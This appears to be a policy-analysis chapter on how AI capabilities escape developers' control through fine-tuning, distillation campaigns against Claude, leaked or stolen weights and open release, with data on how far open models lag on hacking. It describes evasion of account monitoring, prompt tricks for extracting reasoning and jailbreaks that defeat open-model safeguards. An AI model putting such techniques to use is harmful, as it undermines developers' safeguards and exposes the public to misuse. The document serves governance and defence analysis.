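*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares ways a government could close this gap. It could require the people who modify models to, for example, test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. But there are many of them, from individuals to large corporations, and they often know too little about the original model to judge what they have changed. A government could instead make the original developer responsible for limiting the risks of modification. Original developers are fewer and richer, but they can't foresee every change, and they might respond by forbidding useful ones. The lightest option is to publish voluntary guidance and clarify when a modifier is liable for harm under existing law.

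They recommend guidance for both groups now, and some duties on original developers wherever governments regulate them. Governments should also watch what modifiers do and be ready to impose targeted duties if modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Duties on the original developer make the most sense for deliberate attacks. A criminal who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model will ignore a duty to test it, so the developer's last chance to act is before release, when it can still withhold the weights.

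When fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals by accident, a duty on the modifier could be light and useful. A company that fine-tunes a model for public use could test it on a standard set of harmful requests before and after, and repair its refusals if they had weakened. The repair might take only ten examples, based on Guo and colleagues' evidence. Such a rule would depend on how the model's behaviour had changed, so it would cover the small fine-tunes that a compute threshold misses.

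## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities using only its answers, whereas a customer who wants to fine-tune the model needs its weights or the developer's cooperation. In distillation, a developer collects answers to many prompts from a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. The teacher stays on its own developer's servers throughout.

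Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities its teacher gives to each possible next word. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial APIs don't reveal enough for outsiders to do this, so they train on the teacher's text alone.

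A student model trained on a teacher model's answers has none of the teacher's classifiers or account monitoring, and its users never accepted the teacher's terms. The student may learn some refusals if the collected answers include them, but its developer can delete those examples. The developer may not need to request anything forbidden to teach the student hacking, which overlaps so heavily with programming that a student can learn much of it from Claude's answers to ordinary coding requests. Safeguards will probably be better at keeping a student from learning dangerous biology, because the teacher withholds the answers it would need to learn from.

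### Anthropic's report of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies on politically sensitive subjects | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
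| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which gives a student model examples of how to reach an answer. In others, it had Claude grade answers for use in another model's reinforcement learning. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types and later tried to reconstruct Claude's own reasoning.

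Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The companies reached Claude through proxy resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Qian, who described the Chinese resale market, objects that officials mistake a general grey market for a targeted scheme. This is a good reason not to assume that every account in such a network was used for copying, but it is less persuasive as an explanation of the prompts. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all seeking the same narrow ability. An ordinary software company might send that many similar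 prompts, but it would have little reason to spread them over hundreds of accounts.

Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It described its evidence but didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the metadata. Lambert suspected that DeepSeek's use was the work of a small team that most of the company didn't know about.

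Just Security reports that in the same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, reports that Google also published evidence of such campaigns.

CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* summarises a statement in which China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. These claims are compatible if the Chinese companies distilled only their own models. Critics in the West questioned Anthropic's right to complain. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books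 it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against the three developers.

### The government's response

On 23 April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy American models on an industrial scale, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The administration promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. Kratsios conceded that the copies did not match the originals' full abilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. But he said copying let foreign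 companies remove security protocols.

A larger campaign followed despite the memo and Anthropic's defences. In a letter to two senators, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

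In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to develop its model Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or be added to the Entity List, according to CTech. The Entity List restricts a company's access to American technology. The threat had limited credibility because the administration had held off on listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with China, even though an interagency panel had approved the listing in 2025 (The Next Web, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). By mid-October the administration had listed no one in response to the distillation claims (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

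It is doubtful whether export law covers answers to prompts, and a former head of export administration told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that it doesn't. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to publish a list of copyists and consider them for the Entity List, and would let the president freeze their property. A House committee advanced the bill in April, but in mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it.

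### How much ability the answers carry

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, were enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into smaller open-weight models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%, so a model can be too small to copy a larger one's abilities well.

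Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax collected perhaps 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. If Anthropic had blocked 96% of them, MiniMax would still have had 4 billion. The Alibaba campaign averaged 800,000 exchanges about every 30 hours. These comparisons probably make copying look easier than it is, because R1's examples were chosen for training, whereas an exchange with a coding agent may contain only one step of a long task.

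*The Distillation Game* (2026) directly measured the transfer of abilities from commercial models by fine-tuning Llama 3.2, an open-weight model with 3 billion weights, on worked solutions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Training material | School-level problems (GSM8K) | Harder problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
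| Gemini's worked solutions | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude's worked solutions | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT's worked solutions | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The worked solutions improved the student's results a lot on the easier test and a little on the harder one. Some of the gain on the easier test may reflect the student learning to write out its working and present an answer, rather than learning new mathematics. A large developer's student model would already have those skills, so it would have less to gain.

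### Whether copying is the core of Chinese progress

On 8 September three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly found that much of China's apparent progress rested on extracted capabilities.

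The agencies' public evidence doesn't establish this. They say that DeepSeek used American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the American models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period and months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so in the advisory. They may also have classified evidence. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions but concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one company.

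Independent analysts mostly think distillation is useful but not decisive. Lambert calculated that Moonshot and MiniMax might together have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a company nearly match the leading models with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined.

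Reinforcement learning is the main technical reason to doubt how much a company gains by copying. A company can use another model's answers to prepare its own model for this stage of training, but its model must still attempt tasks millions of times on the company's own chips. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that copying matters less as this stage grows. Copying remains valuable when a company moves into a subject where its models are weak.

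The agencies say Moonshot used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. MiniMax's switch shows that a company can start collecting answers within a day, so Moonshot could have used some of Fable 5's answers in a late round of training. Those answers seem much less likely to account for most of K3's abilities.

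If developers stopped all distillation, Chinese progress would probably slow for a while, and independent companies would be hurt more than large ones with their own data, according to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*. Losing access to chips may be worse. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it lost all its overseas computing.

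The share of a rival's progress that comes from copying matters more for trade policy than for a scoped safety claim. If a developer's safety claim relies on it being the only source of a dangerous ability for a year, and copying helps a rival reproduce that ability in eight months, the claim fails even if the rival did most of the work itself.

### Finding copyists in ordinary traffic

The Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer's coding agent can easily make that many in an hour. A limit on each account's use would therefore hinder ordinary customers long before it stopped someone copying the model. The person copying it can also halve the use per account by doubling the number of accounts.

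Anthropic looks for signs that accounts are linked, such as repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable skills. The three agencies also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. People copying models have adapted by spreading requests over several companies' services and switching automatically when one blocks them.

Developers could counter this by comparing records. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. However, Just Security notes that companies have limited their exchanges because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. Just Security suggests that the government issue guidance like its 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. Anthropic has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters most often exploited.

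### Making the answers less useful

Many developers hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary. Lambert thinks this makes copying harder, because answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. But *The Distillation Game* found that summaries still noticeably improved a student model trained on them, and DeepSeek's prompts show that someone copying a model can ask it for an explanation instead. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest users from checking how the model reached its conclusion.

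Copyists may also exploit API features, such as the option some APIs give customers to write the beginning of the model's answer. Tests of defences often overlook attackers who go beyond plain prompts, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026). Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history in ways that could expose the model's reasoning.

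A developer can also rewrite answers so that they stay correct but a model trained on them learns less, or put a hidden mark in them to help trace copies. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) studies both methods. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copyists, but they also report that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such changes. An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without knowing why, a drawback shared by the invisible safeguards for which Anthropic apologised in June.

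None of these methods detects someone who buys genuine customers' past conversations with the model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to stop than direct querying. The developer sees only programmers doing ordinary work, and the sale takes place later, outside its systems. Limiting a model to a few vetted customers would reduce the supply of such conversations, but Lambert does not expect any leading developer to stop selling API access soon.

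## Open release and leaked weights

A company that distils a model gets an imitation, which it has to train itself. Someone who obtains the weights gets the original with all its abilities and can use it the same day. From then on the developer can't see that person's requests, ban them, install a better classifier or withdraw the model. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, the developer loses these options permanently. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

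A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over two hours. To recall the model, somebody would have to delete every copy, because anyone who still had one could make more. If 1,000 people had a copy and each deletion had an independent 99% chance of succeeding, about ten copies would survive on average, and the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000.

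Some control passes to whoever runs the model. The largest open models need expensive servers, so many people use them through a hosting company. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, notes in its guidance *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that such a host can monitor use much as an app developer can. The host could close a criminal's account, but the criminal could rent chips and run another copy. The need for servers also declines over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year.

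### Leaks and theft

Developers publish most open weights deliberately, but Meta's first LLaMA model leaked after Meta shared it with approved applicants. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and reviewed researchers' applications individually. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies spread through BitTorrent, where people who download a file also share it with others. A week later a programmer published software that could run LLaMA on a laptop. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for general download that July.

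The French developer Mistral had a similar leak. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and people noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's closed models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an old model and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. The copy carried a watermark, which might have helped to identify the source but couldn't undo the leak. On the model's page, Mensch suggested only that the uploader consider giving credit.

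Model weights can be stolen even when no partner is careless with them. In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells tools for writing and illustrating stories, and its image models were soon circulating online.

The Discord group that reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 reportedly used a contractor's access to the model, which ran on servers that Anthropic could control. If the contractor had held the weights, the group could have kept the model for good. A developer that wants outside help with testing therefore takes a much smaller risk by giving testers access to a service than by giving them the weights.

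A leaked closed model can also be more dangerous than an equally capable one that its developer chose to publish. Moonshot cut some hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to release the weights. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5.2, which its developer never meant to publish, wouldn't get its classifiers and so would have something close to Mythos 5.2.

### RAND's five security levels

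In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describe five levels of protection against theft, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
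| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A company can meet many of the requirements of the lower security levels with ordinary good practice, such as strong logins and prompt software updates. At the higher levels, it has to restrict which staff can reach the weights, isolate the machines that hold them and check its hardware suppliers. Nevo and colleagues thought no company could reach SL5 without help from national security agencies.

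When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists and most insiders. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that targeted the company specifically, which puts it close to SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels directly. It recommended SL2 for models with dangerous abilities in hacking or biology, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. The companies set these targets themselves, and outsiders had little way to check whether the companies met them.

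A claim that Fable is safe because classifiers screen every request assumes that nobody has stolen the weights. If Anthropic's security stops criminals but not a determined state, the claim holds only against criminals. After a theft, the danger to the public depends on what the thief does with the weights. An intelligence service would probably keep them to itself, so other attackers would gain nothing. An activist or a disgruntled employee might post them online, which would give every attacker the model without the classifiers.

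### Restrictions that keep some force

A developer that intends to publish weights can still enforce restrictions until it does. In a staged release, it gives out access gradually and watches for problems. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes of the model between February and November. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a much shorter first stage. Moonshot opened the API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

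Moonshot could have withdrawn the model during those 12 days if customers had found something alarming. But 12 days is very little time for outside testing, and testers may not start until the weights are out. AISI planned to test the previous model, Kimi K3, only after its weights were public. A staged release is a useful restriction only if the developer is willing to stop partway, which is harder once it has promised a date.

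After release, sites that host a model's weights can remove them. Partnership on AI's guidance, which draws on an April 2024 workshop held with GitHub, recommends that hosts have clear moderation rules. In its example, which concerns sexual images of real people made without their consent, a developer can screen its training data for harmful material, a host can enforce its rules against models tailored to making such images, and a social network can limit how far the images spread.

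These steps make a harmful model harder for casual users to find, but a model removed from one site often turns up on another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai banned models made to depict real people. By July, the news outlet 404 Media had found more than 5,000 such models that users had reuploaded to Hugging Face.

Model cards are documents that developers publish with a model to describe its abilities and limits. They do not directly restrict anyone, but they can help an honest company avoid a use that the developer knows is unsafe. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

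| What the model came with | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| A stated licence | 85% |
| Safety-specific fields in the card | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

Many of the cards' safety sections were too vague to act on. A developer might warn that the model "may generate harmful content" without saying which tests it ran or what made the model fail. Developers also rarely disclosed in the cards whether they had trained the model on another model's answers, so a company that built on it couldn't tell where the model's refusal behavior came from. Popular models weren't better documented than obscure ones. Chae and colleagues measured the depth of documentation by counting keywords, a crude method because a long list of risks can be less useful than one good test result.

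They propose a standard safety card that covers a model's ancestry, the source of its safety training and its behaviour under attack. They also propose standard use policies and licences written for open models. The card seems the most promising part. If a hospital learns from the card that a model's refusals fail in long conversations, it can add its own filter and has good reason to. A better licence would still face the legal problems that affect existing ones.

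Partnership on AI distinguishes reckless use, which comes from ignorance or poor judgement, from deliberate misuse. Model cards and guidance can reduce recklessness. To address misuse, Partnership on AI suggests that governments may need to invest in public safety measures outside the model, such as biosecurity.

Only limits built into the weights remain in every copy, and these have been weak in recent open models. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers overcame this by asking again a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with Z.ai, but AISI's experience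 with other open models is similar. Developers can also leave an ability out of training, which is harder to undo.

### Why developers and users want open weights

Open weights give users independence from the developer. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a company can adapt the model to its work without asking permission. AISI also points out that an open model is a stable base because no provider can alter or discontinue it. This permanence makes open release dangerous, but it is also a reason some customers want open models. Legion LegalTech's developers lost Fable 5 overnight in June because of a government order, whereas an open model on the company's own servers would have kept working.

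Researchers also need weights for some kinds of safety work, including part of AISI's own. Open models are often cheap, which benefits attackers as well as legitimate users. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

Supporters of open models argue that they help defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital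 can't.

Both have a point, because defenders differ in how quickly they can fix flaws. A browser maker can send a fix to most users automatically, so one discovery protects millions of people. But a hospital that depends on an old scanner whose software nobody updates gains little from an open model that finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

### How far open models lag behind

Restricting a dangerous ability in a closed model protects the public only until people can get the same ability elsewhere. The time open models take to catch up is therefore a rough estimate of how long the protection lasts.

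Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones using the Progress Index, a score of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Other major open models lagged by 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 95 days (Kimi K3), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 175 days (Amazon Ergo).

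The gap also grows between releases. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro had gone from 64 days behind to 93 simply because 29 days had passed. The 64-day figure is the better measure of how long a restriction on Fable 5.1 lasted, since the later growth reflects how far open models trail newer closed ones.

Epoch AI instead averages the lag over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated every model's score many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The 5% rule favors open models, and the average rises to six months if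 they have to score strictly higher.

Public benchmarks may further overstate open models' abilities, because developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

General ability is also a poor guide to any particular danger. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, but it scored 32.2% in a hacking evaluation, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

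AISI directly measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. It got as far into the network as a model released nearly seven months earlier, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

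Later tests by AISI suggest that the gap has broadly held. They found K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released about five months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The comparison used three new networks with stronger defences, and neither model could complete a fourth, AISI's hardest. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a slightly longer gap for GLM-5.3 in October, using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

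### When a claim made today would expire

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. If past lags held, an open model would match it on roughly these dates.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag | Open model matches Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | General | 64 days | 12 January 2027 |
| Epoch AI, average | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule | March or May 2027 |
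| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months | March to June 2027 |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months | May to June 2027 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, on private tests | 8–10 months | July to September 2027 |

The first date is probably too early, because K3.1 Pro came unusually close to the leading models. Any of the dates could be wrong if a developer makes a sudden advance or decides to keep its next model closed.

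Suppose novices with unguarded help from Fable 5.2 would carry out two serious cyberattacks a month, and its safeguards prevent nine in ten of them, or 1.8 a month. The safeguards will have prevented about seven attacks if an open model catches up after four months, or 18 if it takes ten months. Once it does, they will prevent few attacks, because most attackers will download the open model.

If somebody publishes a model comparable to Fable 5.2 without effective safeguards, the claim "Attackers can't get this level of help" becomes false, while the claim "Fable 5.2 adds little to the risk" becomes easier to defend because attackers have an alternative. A developer that writes a safety case that covers a year should therefore list a rival's open release, along with new jailbreaks, among the events that require an update.

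Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models like Mythos Preview were now available to attackers. Anthropic's restriction still limited who could use Mythos Preview, but it no longer kept that level of ability from everyone else.

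The lag also affects how much developers should spend on protecting weights. A thief who steals a model five months before an equally capable open release gains five months' use of it, which may be worth a great deal to a state planning an attack but much less to a company that wants a cheap chatbot. Security is most valuable for the newest models, including unreleased ones.

### Whether the interval is long enough to prepare

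AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers have similar tools. But Project Glasswing's partners found flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. At a hypothetical rate of 1,500 fixes a month, maintainers would have repaired 6,000 of the first 10,000 flaws after four months and all of them after about seven. Thousands of known flaws could therefore still be open when a capable open model arrives, depending on where the lag falls within AISI's estimated range.

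A published fix can even help attackers at first, because it shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on the Firefox browser, whose developer, Mozilla, publishes some fixes before shipping them to users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved passwords. Defenders can respond by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which costs much less than finding every flaw in advance.

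According to Blanco, Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But victims often take months to discover a break-in, and investigators may not be able to tell which model the attacker used, since a private copy leaves no records with the developer.

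Governments could use the interval to decide which open releases to accept. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models covered certain closed models but apparently not open ones. Yet review before release matters more for open models, because nobody can recall them afterward.

Preparation would be harder in biology. Software companies can patch millions of machines within days, but there is no comparable way to protect people against a new pathogen. Developing a vaccine, stockpiling protective equipment and getting companies that make DNA to screen their orders can each take longer than four to seven months. AISI warns that its estimate covers only hacking, so the lag in biology may be longer or shorter.
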